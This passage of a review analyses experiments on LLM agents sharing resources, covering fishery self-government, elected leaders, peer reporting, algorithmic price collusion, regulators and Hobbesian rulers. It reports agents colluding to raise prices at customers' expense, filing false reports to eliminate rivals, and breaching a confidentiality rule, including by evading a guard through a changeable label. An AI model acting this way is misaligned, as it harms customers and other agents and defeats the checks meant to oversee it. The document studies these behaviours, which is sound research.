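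Gupta and colleagues removed imitation and voting separately and together, using three models. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. Imitation may help so little because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs down. Groups that started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone, longer than when they could also imitate one another. An informal norm can thus help even when no authority backs it, though the option to punish may have contributed. The benefit also depended on the model, as GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds with voting alone and those of the other two models lasted 32.3.

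In a larger comparison of seven models, the researchers gave agents a selfish or an altruistic starting belief, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". When the fish bred quickly, the choice of model accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in survival, and the mix of selfish and altruistic agents for only 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, even when its agents started out selfish, because it kept adjusting its fishing effort. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious norms and lasted about 30 rounds. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic fished so little that an agent starved while fish were still plentiful.

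## The same fishery when agents make and enforce rules

Gupta and colleagues' agents could vote for a fishing limit, but nothing prevented an agent from exceeding it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write their own laws and vote on them, and the laws that pass are binding.

### Laws written as programs

Five agents again share GovSim's 100-ton lake, where leftover fish double each round, but each agent now needs 7 tons a round to live. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. Each game lasts 12 rounds and is played at one of three levels of scarcity.

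| Level | Lake's final capacity | Yield per round at that capacity | Needs of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 100 tons | 50 tons | 35 tons |
| Strained | 65 tons | 32.5 tons | 35 tons |
| Fatal | 56 tons | 28 tons | 35 tons |

The lake shrinks over the first few rounds at the strained and fatal levels. Five agents can survive the strained level if they save the early surplus, but fishing alone cannot keep all five alive at the fatal level.

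After fishing and talking, each agent may propose one law, written as a short program. A law can limit catches, set fines, move fish between agents' accounts and a common treasury, or expel members. A checker runs the program on a copy of the game and rejects it if, for example, it creates fish out of nothing or sets a catch limit too low for an agent to survive. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the changes the law would make immediately. If a majority approves, the program runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. By default, an agent that exceeds a catch limit forfeits the whole excess, so enforcement is perfect and uses no resources.

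The ungoverned groups play the same game and can talk, but cannot make laws.

### What self-government changed

Rehm ran each of eight models five times per condition, so each cell in the next table covers 40 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expulsion does not count as starvation, so a group that expels four members and keeps one can still succeed.

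| Level | Ungoverned | Self-governed |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain with ample fish looks large but is uncertain. In 12 matched pairs of runs only the governed group succeeded, and in 3 only the ungoverned group did. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six tests of governance, and correcting for all six raises the p-value to .211, which is weak evidence that self-government helped at all.

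Results also differed by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all five ungoverned runs and succeeded in four of five governed ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. Mistral Large 3 failed in all ten runs. Its ungoverned groups never overfished, but on average more than three of their five agents starved even though the lake stayed healthy.

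Even if the gain is real, enforcement may not fully explain it. An agent that writes a law has to think about how the lake works, and the trial run gives it feedback. A researcher could isolate the effect of enforcement by letting agents write, test and vote on laws in the same way but never enforcing them.

### Why voters reject the laws that could save them

Suppose the lake has reached its fatal capacity of 56 tons and nobody has any savings. The checker rejects any catch limit below what an agent needs, so the group can reduce demand only by having fewer members. The table shows what happens if all five keep fishing to survive.

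| Round | Fish at start | Fish left after five agents take 7 tons each | Agents the starting stock could support indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 42 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | not enough for all five | 1 |

If the group expels one member immediately, the lake can support four. After two rounds of delay, it can support only one. In Rehm's runs, all seven groups that first expelled someone in the opening three rounds lasted to the end without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The samples are small, and the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

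At the fatal level, the agents proposed 147 expulsion laws under majority voting but passed only 5, whereas they passed a third of their proposed catch limits. Of the 147 expulsion laws, 118 would have immediately expelled agents named on the ballot, usually at least two. The named agents voted for these laws only 6 per cent of the time. Self-interest can explain that, but not why agents who would have kept their places voted yes only 18 per cent of the time.

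The 2.5 per cent reflects a single success, which came from one of the two laws that passed despite naming their victims. The law expelled four of the five agents, including its author, so the group "survived" as one agent fishing alone. Three of the four expelled agents had voted for it.

To find out what made voters refuse, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and varied when the expulsion would happen and whether the ballot named the agent to be expelled. The deferred version would expel an agent only if the stock fell to 10 tons or less. The table shows how often agents approved each version.

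| Expulsion | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15% | 9% |
| Deferred | 55% | 33% |

Deferring the law made much more difference than leaving its victim unnamed. Naming the victim of a deferred law mattered mainly when the victim was the voter, in which case the voter's approval fell from 54 to 15 per cent. In an earlier round of the test, about two-thirds of those who voted on the deferred version with an unnamed victim mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes, so most had not overlooked it.

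The deferred law may never expel anyone, however, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. But it may also act too late, because a stock of 10 tons yields only 5 tons a round, less than one agent needs. A law with an earlier trigger might both pass and work. In a run where the agents could reason at length, they voted 3–2 for a law that would expel members once the stock fell below 60 per cent of the lake's capacity. The law removed one agent in the next round, and the group reached the end of the run without starvation.

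Votes also depended heavily on the prompt. In another test at the fatal level, agents approved a law expelling themselves 34 per cent of the time. Adding a note that praised sacrifice for the community raised approval to 91 per cent, while a note telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Rehm cautions that 91 per cent is an upper limit on the effect of such framing, because the first note also promised a reward for sacrifice.

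### More thought, one lawmaker or a full treasury

Rehm tried three changes to self-government at the fatal level. In the first, agents used extended reasoning, working through a problem at length before answering. In the second, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. In the third, the treasury started with 100 tons, which agents could distribute only by passing a law.

| Version | Lasted 12 rounds, nobody starved | Average number of agents left at the end |
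|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Single lawmaker | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote with a full treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

(Groups that collapsed early count as having no agents left.)

Groups succeeded equally often with extended reasoning and with a treasury, but they kept different numbers of agents. With extended reasoning, agents passed 30 per cent of expulsion laws instead of 3 per cent, and all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. With a treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five agents.

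The single lawmaker enacted every expulsion law it proposed, yet this version left hardly more agents alive than anarchy. Removing the vote was therefore not enough. One reason may be that the lawmaker enacted only 3.3 laws per run, while voters with extended reasoning enacted 10.6. All the successes came from two of the eight models. (A later section looks at rulers who take resources for themselves.)

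The treasury added food as well as changing how the group was governed. At the lake's final capacity, five agents are short by 7 tons a round, or 84 tons over the whole game. The treasury holds 100 tons, enough to make that capacity no longer fatal, so the gain cannot be credited to self-government alone. A fairer baseline would be an ungoverned group in which each agent starts with 20 tons of savings.

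Even so, 29 of the 40 groups with a treasury failed. One group passed a law that topped up poor agents' accounts but did not deduct the money from the treasury. The law passed its trial run because no agent was poor at the time. Whenever the law later triggered a payment, the checker cancelled it because it would have created resources out of nothing.

The experiment also lacks an ungoverned group with extended reasoning. Every success with extended reasoning involved expulsion, so laws clearly played a part. But the agents with extended reasoning also overfished less often, and some of that improvement might have appeared without laws.

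### Do rules have to be binding?

An elected leader may change a group's behaviour without any power to enforce. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this in another version of GovSim. In most runs, eight agents fished for up to six rounds, and the stock multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 after each catch. Four agents were candidates who each wrote a plan for the fishery, and the other four elected one of them leader every round. All eight saw the winner's plan but chose their own catches. The leader's only privilege was to see the true catch figures and report on them, truthfully or not.

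Averaged over the models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more in total and lasted 128.6 per cent longer than groups without a leader. The next table gives results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty. It also includes groups with one permanent leader, whose character the prompt specified.

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
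| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, wants to beat the others | 101 | 1.1 |
| Permanent, wants a high catch for itself | 165 | 3.2 |
| Permanent, puts the others first | 182 | 5.2 |
| Permanent, wants a good result for everyone | 221 | 5.8 |

The best permanent leader did better than the elected ones. Elections are still useful if nobody knows in advance which agent will lead well, because voters mostly chose group-minded candidates and often gave no votes to the most competitive one.

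The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret, because the candidates' characters also affected how much they fished. In groups with a majority of group-minded candidates, those candidates took about 3 to 4 units a round, although each agent could on average have taken 6.25 from a full lake without shrinking the stock. The leaderless groups had only neutral agents. Part of the gain may therefore come from the restrained agents rather than the election. A leaderless group with the same four characters would show how much the election added.

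Longer survival did not always bring a much larger catch. Among groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4.1, those without a leader caught all 100 units in the first round and collapsed. Groups with mostly group-minded candidates lasted five rounds on average but caught only 117 units, 17 per cent more.

Since nobody had to obey the leader, these groups were still ungoverned, like Ostrom's players who could only talk.

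*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared unenforced and enforced rules more directly, in a task where one agent had to get a confidential file processed. Sending the file to a specialist at another organisation offered the highest payoff but was forbidden without approval. The study tested the agent under six regimes, comprising no rule, three written instructions and two automatic guards. Without a rule, the agent broke the restriction in 12.0 per cent of 384 episodes. With a detailed written rule, it never tried to. The better guard also prevented every violation, but it had to block attempts in 51 episodes. The other guard relied on a label that the agent could change, and it let 22 violations through.

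So a written rule can work as well as an enforced one when the model tends to follow rules. This would not be true of the orchard's learners, because they respond only to reward.

The same paper has a separate experiment on a shared resource that does not test any of those six regimes. Four agents each make one request for computing power from a pool of 100 units. If their requests exceed the pool, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Two versions limit every request to 30 units, but the agents are told the number in only one of them. The limit is equally binding in both, so any difference between them comes from whether the agents know the number.

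Announcing a limit of 30 units can lead a few agents that need less to ask for exactly 30. Among such agents told to maximise their own payoff, 7 of 256 asked for 30 when they knew the limit, and none did when it was secret. When they were told to maximise the group's welfare, 16 asked for 30 when they knew the limit, compared with 2 when it was secret. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the 7 and the 16 to zero.

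In an unplanned analysis after the main one, Abdullah X also found that GPT-4.1 Mini agents told to pursue their own payoff had an efficiency score of 0.997 with no limit on requests. Agents told to maximise the group's welfare scored only 0.825 under the same conditions, because some requested enough for the whole group instead of for their own task. A secret limit raised their score to 0.958, and a congestion charge raised it to 0.968. Both rules helped these agents, but they still scored below the self-interested agents with no rule. The loss came from misunderstanding the task, not from selfish incentives. The result needs to be repeated because it comes from one model in 24 test cases.

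### When agents report one another

In Rehm's fishery, a program monitors every catch and enforces the laws automatically. In many real systems, somebody has to report violations, and the reporter may have ulterior motives. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three settings, including a fishery adapted from GovSim. Between 4 and 20 agents share the fishery for 15 rounds under guidelines that call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting. Any agent can report another, and the penalty is permanent removal.

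Half the agents in each group are "bad". Some run on a model that the researchers trained on harmful examples from unrelated areas, such as bad medical advice. Others are prompted to win at all costs, in some cases by abusing the reports.

The baseline removes anyone who is reported. The alternatives first ask a small language model to check reports. One also removes agents who file reports that fail the check, and two give each agent a reputation that determines how much its reports count. In the fishery scores below, 1 means that the system removes agents no more accurately than chance, and higher scores mean that it catches more violators for each innocent agent it removes.

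| How the system handles reports | Bad agents trained on harmful examples | Bad agents told to win at all costs | Bad agents told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Check reports first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Check, with reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Check, with reputation and growing penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

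The crude rule worked fairly well with the badly trained agents because their reports in the fishery were mostly accurate. A greedy neighbour leaves fewer fish for a selfish agent, so the agent has good reason to report that neighbour. In the other two settings, agents compete for customers or attention and gain from removing any rival, and the same kind of agent filed many more false reports. Agents told to win by any means filed false reports in the fishery too.

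The last system in the table is meant for agents that mix true and false reports. An agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets the severity of the penalty. Each false report costs more than the one before. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. After ten confirmed and ten false reports, its reputation is about 0.07 if k is 3, so it would take about ten reports from agents like this to trigger one. Under the simpler reputation system, which counts true and false reports equally, the same agent would still have a reputation of 0.52, and two such reports would be enough. No system was best in every setting, but the one with growing penalties was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

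These scores measure whether a system removes the right agents, not how many fish the group catches or whether the lake lasts. Ye and Steinhardt also didn't compare their systems with a fishery that had no reporting, so the gain over anarchy is unknown. It could be negative for the crude rule. When the bad agents had been told to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the group within three rounds, before overfishing could have much effect.

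## Firms whose agents learn to restrict output

When the agents in the fishery fished less, the group did better and nobody outside it lost. If the agents are firms, their restraint reduces supply, so their customers pay higher prices. Ungoverned agents can therefore do harm by cooperating, which competition law is meant to prevent.

### A market with the payoffs of a commons

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns

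q(1 − q − r).

This profit is highest at q = (1 − r)/2, so each firm produces 1/3 at the selfish equilibrium. If the firms colluded, they would produce a total of 1/2, which maximises their joint profit, Q(1 − Q). The table also includes the customers' benefit, Q²/2, measured as before by how much more they would have paid than they did.

| | Output | Price | Joint profit | Customers' benefit | Total welfare |
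|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Competition in quantities | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Price equal to cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By colluding, the firms gain 1/36 and their customers lose three and a half times as much.

The firms' payoff has the same form as the one in Ostrom's commons game. Her players' net gain from X tokens is X(18 − 0.25X), which equals 1,296 × Q(1 − Q) when Q = X/72. The yield lost when her players overuse the commons goes to nobody, but the money two firms lose through a lower price when they expand output stays with their customers. Restraint therefore raises welfare in the commons and lowers it in the market. The agents' incentives are identical in both, so an agent that learns only from its own reward can't tell which game it is playing.

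The price of anarchy doesn't show the difference either. It is (1/4)/(2/9) = 9/8 if only profits count and (1/2)/(4/9) = 9/8 if customers count too, but the remedy is to limit output in the first case and to increase it in the second. The two ratios match only when there are two firms.

| Firms | Price of anarchy, profits only | Price of anarchy, customers included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
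| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 2.53 | 1.01 |

Colluding firms are tempted to cheat. If each makes 1/4, one of them could make 3/8 instead and earn 9/64 rather than 1/8, a gain of 1/64. If its rival responds by making 1/3 from then on, the cheater earns 1/72 less in every later round than it would have by colluding. Cheating is unprofitable if the firm values the next round at least 9/17 (about 53 per cent) as much as the current one. Collusion can be an equilibrium under anarchy, without a contract or communication, as long as each firm expects the other to punish cheating.

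### Do pricing programs really collude?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a limited time and then gradually returned to high ones. This also happened when the firms had different costs or demand, when there were more firms, and when the market was uncertain.

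Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gives benchmarks for a two-firm version in which each unit costs 1 to make. The equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.93. At the higher price, the share of potential customers who buy from either firm falls from about 94 per cent to 73 per cent, so raising prices restricts output here too.

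The main objection is that some of these programs may have failed to find a better price. If both firms charge 1.93, one of them can cut its price to 1.66 and earn about 22 per cent more profit for a round. A program that rarely experiments might never learn this. In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues called collusion "genuine" if the firms sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing one another, and "spurious" if they overlook a profitable cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adopts these terms and cites Abada and Lambin, who in 2023 attributed apparent collusion between Q-learners to poor exploration.

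Two other papers, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cite evidence that Q-learners stop colluding if they explore enough. The second also cites a study in which collusion broke down when the programs moved from their training environment to a market, and finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. But high prices can also arise without Q-learning or threats. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), much simpler programs estimate demand and then choose the price that looks best. They experiment independently, but their prices become correlated and end up above the competitive level.

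Customers pay the same high price whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better exploration might fix a learning error, but it could help a cartel find an effective way to punish defectors.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly whether firms punish a rival for cheating. They copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compare its rival's next moves with those in the original. A rival that only maximises its current profit would respond with a cut 29 to 44 per cent as large. Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' game responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the cheater's, and cheating lost money, which makes this genuine collusion. In a financial trading game, however, Q-learners restricted their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but they never reacted to a cheater, and cheating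 was profitable.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices. One model trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each played against a copy of itself, both charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the equilibrium profit. The researchers then forced one firm in each pair to cut its price by 10 per cent. In the first pair, that firm earned more because the other ignored the cut. In the second, the other firm matched the cut in full, and the firm that made it lost money. Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished these pairs. The second result was fragile, as only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced high prices.

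Of nine language-model pricing agents that the researchers prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

### Two firms that divide two products

Firms can also avoid competing by dividing the market, with each leaving some products or customers to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two GPT-4o agents that each chose how much of products A and B to make. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. Firm 1 could make A for 40 and B for 50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. Neither could make more than 100 units per round across both products. The agents could not communicate, but they saw past results and wrote notes to read in later rounds.

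At the selfish equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of its expensive one. The agents specialised more than this in all ten runs. Lin and colleagues describe this extra specialisation as market division, which competition authorities treat as illegal.

In eight of the ten runs, however, the firms divided the market, with each settling on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The total of 85 units per product was higher than the equilibrium total of 73, so customers paid 57.5 instead of the equilibrium price of 63.3.

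Other agents did use their market power. In notes published in a later version of the paper, a GPT-4.1 agent reported a price of 70 for a product its rival had almost abandoned, the price a monopolist would choose. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent reported 72.5. These individual examples don't show how often agents do this.

### No rule, a written ban, or penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same market to compare three regimes. They paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with a copy of itself and with the other two. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

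In the ungoverned regime, each agent had a prompt to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In the second regime, the prompt also banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It included a warning that the firms might be monitored, but nobody enforced the ban.

The third regime added enforcement through fixed public rules, unlike the learned regulators described earlier. One program checked for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in the same direction together, outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising in one product. A second program issued warnings, then fines, and finally suspensions that forced a firm's output to zero for a few rounds. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Before every round, each agent read a notice about both firms' status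 and how to return to good standing.

Even the smallest percentage fine, 35 per cent, is large compared with what firms can gain by colluding. At full collusion, each firm earns 1,800 per round instead of 1,444, a gain of 356. The fine on 1,800 is 630, so it outweighs the gain if the regulator imposes it in more than about 56 per cent of rounds.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 using two measures, each expressed as the percentage by which it exceeded its equilibrium value. *Specialisation* is the difference between a firm's outputs of the two products, divided by their sum. It is about 0.27 at equilibrium and 1 for a firm that makes only one product. *Concentration* is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is about 0.54 at equilibrium and 1 if one firm makes all the sales.

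| Tier | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | none | none | |
| 1, mild | any | any | |
| 2, moderate | above 25% | above 15% | |
| 3, strong | above 75% | above 50% | above 50% and 30% |
| 4, severe | above 150% | above 80% | above 100% and 50% |

A run has to meet only one of the conditions in a row, and it gets the highest tier for which it qualifies. These were the results:

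| | No rule | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe runs | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe runs | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess specialisation | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Firms' profit over a run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

With penalties, severe runs fell from 45 to 5, and the average tier fell in all six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the average tier for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

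So the penalties clearly changed how the firms divided their production. The comparison is weaker evidence that a ban needs fines to work, because the third regime also told the agents each round whether they were in trouble and advised them to "diversify across commodities". The agents under the written ban got no such feedback. Sending the same notices without collecting fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines themselves.

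### Were customers better off?

The experiment does not measure customers' benefit, and the collusion scale is a poor substitute because it ignores total output. The next table applies the scale to four possible outcomes in this market. The first column gives each firm's output of its cheap and expensive products, and the money columns show totals per round.

| Output per firm | Price | Joint profit | Customers' benefit | Total welfare | Tier |
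|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (equilibrium) | 63.3 | 2,889 | 2,689 | 5,578 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 2,875 | 3,613 | 6,488 | 4 |
| 60 and 0 (full collusion) | 70.0 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 | 4 |
| 35 and 20 | 72.5 | 3,175 | 1,513 | 4,688 | 0 |

Two of these tiers are misleading. If the firms make 80 and 5 units, they score as severe colluders, although customers do better than at equilibrium and the firms earn slightly less. Welfare is higher partly because each product comes mostly from the firm that makes it more cheaply. If the firms make 35 and 20 units, they raise their profit by 10 per cent and customers lose over 40 per cent of their benefit, but they score as showing no evidence of collusion. The firms have cut both outputs in the same proportion, so specialisation and concentration stay at their equilibrium values.

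The scale can also classify ordinary selfishness as severe collusion. If a firm's rival makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, the firm's most profitable response is to make 57.5 units of its cheap product and 10 of its expensive one. That puts its specialisation 158 per cent above the equilibrium value, enough for tier 4. This may help explain why the written ban failed, since it required agents both to avoid specialising and to maximise their own firm's profit.

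The reported profits don't show whether the ungoverned firms restricted output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.63 for these firms. This figure equals the profit of a whole run divided by the equilibrium profit of a single round, minus 1. One of the notices they reproduce comes from round 25, so runs could last at least that long. Over 25 rounds, the ungoverned firms' profit would average about 3,190 per round, or 11 per cent above equilibrium, compared with 25 per cent at full collusion. Over 28 rounds or more, the average would be below equilibrium.

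The fall in profit under penalties is also hard to interpret, because the regulator deducted the fines from the firms' profits. The firms earned about $13,000 less per run than without rules. The regulator issued 427 fines over the 90 runs, which would account for about $950 of the loss per run if each fine was the $200 minimum, or about $6,800 if each was as large as the $1,442 fine in one published notice. The rest of the loss could come from lower prices, which benefit customers, or from higher production costs, which benefit nobody.

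The researchers count the fines as a loss to the firms and don't say what happens to the revenue, so the figures can't be added up to measure welfare. The 12 suspensions could also have hurt customers directly, because each one left the other firm as the only seller.

Detection and scoring also overlap, because specialisation and concentration could both trigger penalties and also determined the tier. The researchers had chosen the penalty settings partly because they reduced the highest tiers in pilot runs, although the reported results come from new runs. The lower scores therefore show that firms avoided the behaviour the regulator penalised. Finding out whether customers gained would require each product's price and total output, which the market program already calculates every round.

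### Warnings and hidden damages

Garra measured prices directly in an experiment where pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents played a version of Calvano and colleagues' pricing game under two prompts taken from earlier work by Fish and colleagues. Both prompts included instructions to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. One also included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a note that undercutting the competitor's price usually leads to more sales.

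Garra then added either a written warning that the market was monitored or a system of hidden damages. Under the hidden damages, a firm that charged more than the equilibrium price built up a record of overcharging. The regulator multiplied this record by a probability of detection, which rose with prices, and deducted the result from the firm's profit. The agents weren't told the formula and saw only the remaining profit. On the scale below, 0 is the equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price.

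| | Prompt that warns against hurting profits | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |

With the first prompt, the warning removed more than half of the excess, and the damages removed nearly all of it. This agrees with Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that penalties work better than words, but here the warning seems to have helped. The estimates are rough because each cell covers only seven runs of one model.

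Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old equilibrium pushed prices below the new equilibrium under both prompts. Some of that drop came from ordinary competition, because customers had another place to buy.

The choice of prompt mattered more than either the warning or the damages. Both prompts describe an ungoverned market with the same payoffs, but a study that used only the second would have found no overcharging for a regulator to prevent.

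## Agents under a ruler

Unlike the programs that fined firms and enforced catch limits, a ruler has interests of its own and may use its power over others to get richer. Hobbes nevertheless argued that people without a government should give one sovereign almost unlimited power, because staying ungoverned would be worse.

Hobbes's argument starts from rough equality. Since anyone can harm anyone else, people distrust their neighbours, and someone who expects an attack has good reason to strike first. Even people who would prefer peace can therefore end up at war. Promises don't help, because whoever lays down arms first may be attacked. If everyone agrees to obey a sovereign who punishes violators, each can keep the peace without that risk. The argument predicts that agents will fight if there is no authority and will gain by submitting to one, and researchers can test both predictions on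 artificial agents.

What the sovereign has to do depends on the game's payoffs. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) gives two examples. In the first, each agent gets 4 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the other gets 0. Attacking is better only for an agent that expects to be attacked, so the sovereign only has to convince agents that the others will keep the peace. In the second, a lone attacker gets 4 and mutual peace gives each agent only 3. Attacking is then better whatever the other agent does, so the sovereign has to punish it.

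### A vote to obey

Long built a game in which four Q-learning agents start in the corners of a 16-square grid and take turns moving. An agent claims every square it enters. On its turn, it earns one point for each square it holds and 10 for entering another agent's territory, and it loses 25 if anyone has entered its own territory since its last turn. Not counting the captured land, each invasion lowers the group's total score by 15 points.

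In three runs of a truly ungoverned condition, the agents kept invading each other and scored barely better than random movement. This fits Hobbes's first prediction, but weak learning could also explain it. The game has about 67 million possible states, and the agents learn about each one separately. Even in Long's main runs of 250,000 steps, they could have visited at most 0.4 per cent of those states.

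Long then made three changes at once:

- After every round, the agents could vote to defer to a sovereign. If at least three did, all four stayed where they were for a round and collected the income from their land.
- A successful vote earned every agent a bonus. If the vote failed, those who had voted to defer lost 10 points.
- Whenever one agent learned from a move, the others learned from it too, as if they had been in its position.

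In three runs with these changes, invasions fell to zero and the agents learned to defer reliably. The bonus alone could explain both results. The whole group can earn at most 16 points from its land in a round, but a successful vote gives it 40 or 60 (the thesis lists the bonus as both 10 and 15 per agent). The sovereign here is a rule of the game that gives generous rewards, and unlike Hobbes's sovereign, it has no opportunity to abuse its power.

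The gain from peace may also be small. In a later experiment, Long paired agents trained with and without the three changes. In the only payoff table in the thesis, two peaceful agents averaged 0.459 and two aggressive ones 0.455, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

### Robbers who become rulers

In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the ruler is one of the agents. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each eat one unit of food a day and choose one action: farm, offer a trade, rob another agent of food or land, or give something away. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger agent is more likely to win, with a 73 per cent chance if it is one point stronger. If it concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. It can no longer refuse the robber's demands for food or land, but it expects the robber to protect it from everyone else.

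The researchers ran the basic version four times, and each run ended with one agent ruling all the others. In the run they describe in detail, robbery made up more than 60 per cent of actions at first. All agents had submitted to the same ruler by day 21, after which robbery declined and farming and trade increased.

The prompts contain most of this story. They describe the agents as self-centred and free of ethical restraints, and add, "If food is less than 1, your next action will be to rob food." A robbed agent reads that it wouldn't want to concede to someone it has never lost to, and that conceding becomes the right choice only after many losses. An agent that follows these instructions will fight first and submit later. When Dai and colleagues cut the agents' memory to one day, submission took more than 90 days on average, as one would expect if agents must remember their losses before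 they submit.

When the researchers made the agents' answers less random, the agents did nothing except rob and resist, and a common ruler emerged late or never. The researchers treat less random answers as more intelligent, so on their interpretation smarter agents were less willing to submit. This is surprising because Hobbes expected reason to lead people out of war.

It is also unclear how harsh this state of nature was. The paper gives each agent's starting land as one unit in one passage and ten in another. A farmer harvests half a unit of food per unit of land on average. With one unit, it would starve unless it robbed or traded, and with ten it would grow five times what it eats. One agent offers two units of land for sale in its log on the first day, which fits the larger figure.

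The experiment had no group that stayed ungoverned, so life under the ruler can be compared only with the early part of each run, when the agents also had the least experience. The researchers counted robberies, trades and harvests but did not report how much food the agents ended with, so the experiment can't show whether submission made them better off. Agents stopped resisting the ruler because the rules forbade it.

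### What people do when they can steal

In *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles*, Powell and Wilson (2008) put human subjects in a state of nature and observed how much economic efficiency they achieved. They also tested the economist James Buchanan's conjecture that people would unanimously agree to a social contract against theft. Their design separates two questions that Dai and colleagues' prompts combine: how well people do without a state, which limits how much a state can add, and whether they would choose to leave the state of nature.

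Other laboratory experiments suggest that people don't reliably create order by themselves. In *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights* (Bruner and Boyce, 2013), people competed under anarchy and could pay to make property rights more secure. Without a way to commit in advance, they paid nothing, as the equilibrium predicts. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, some participants could form groups and pool their resources. They did not cooperate more than people who had to act alone, and may have fought more.

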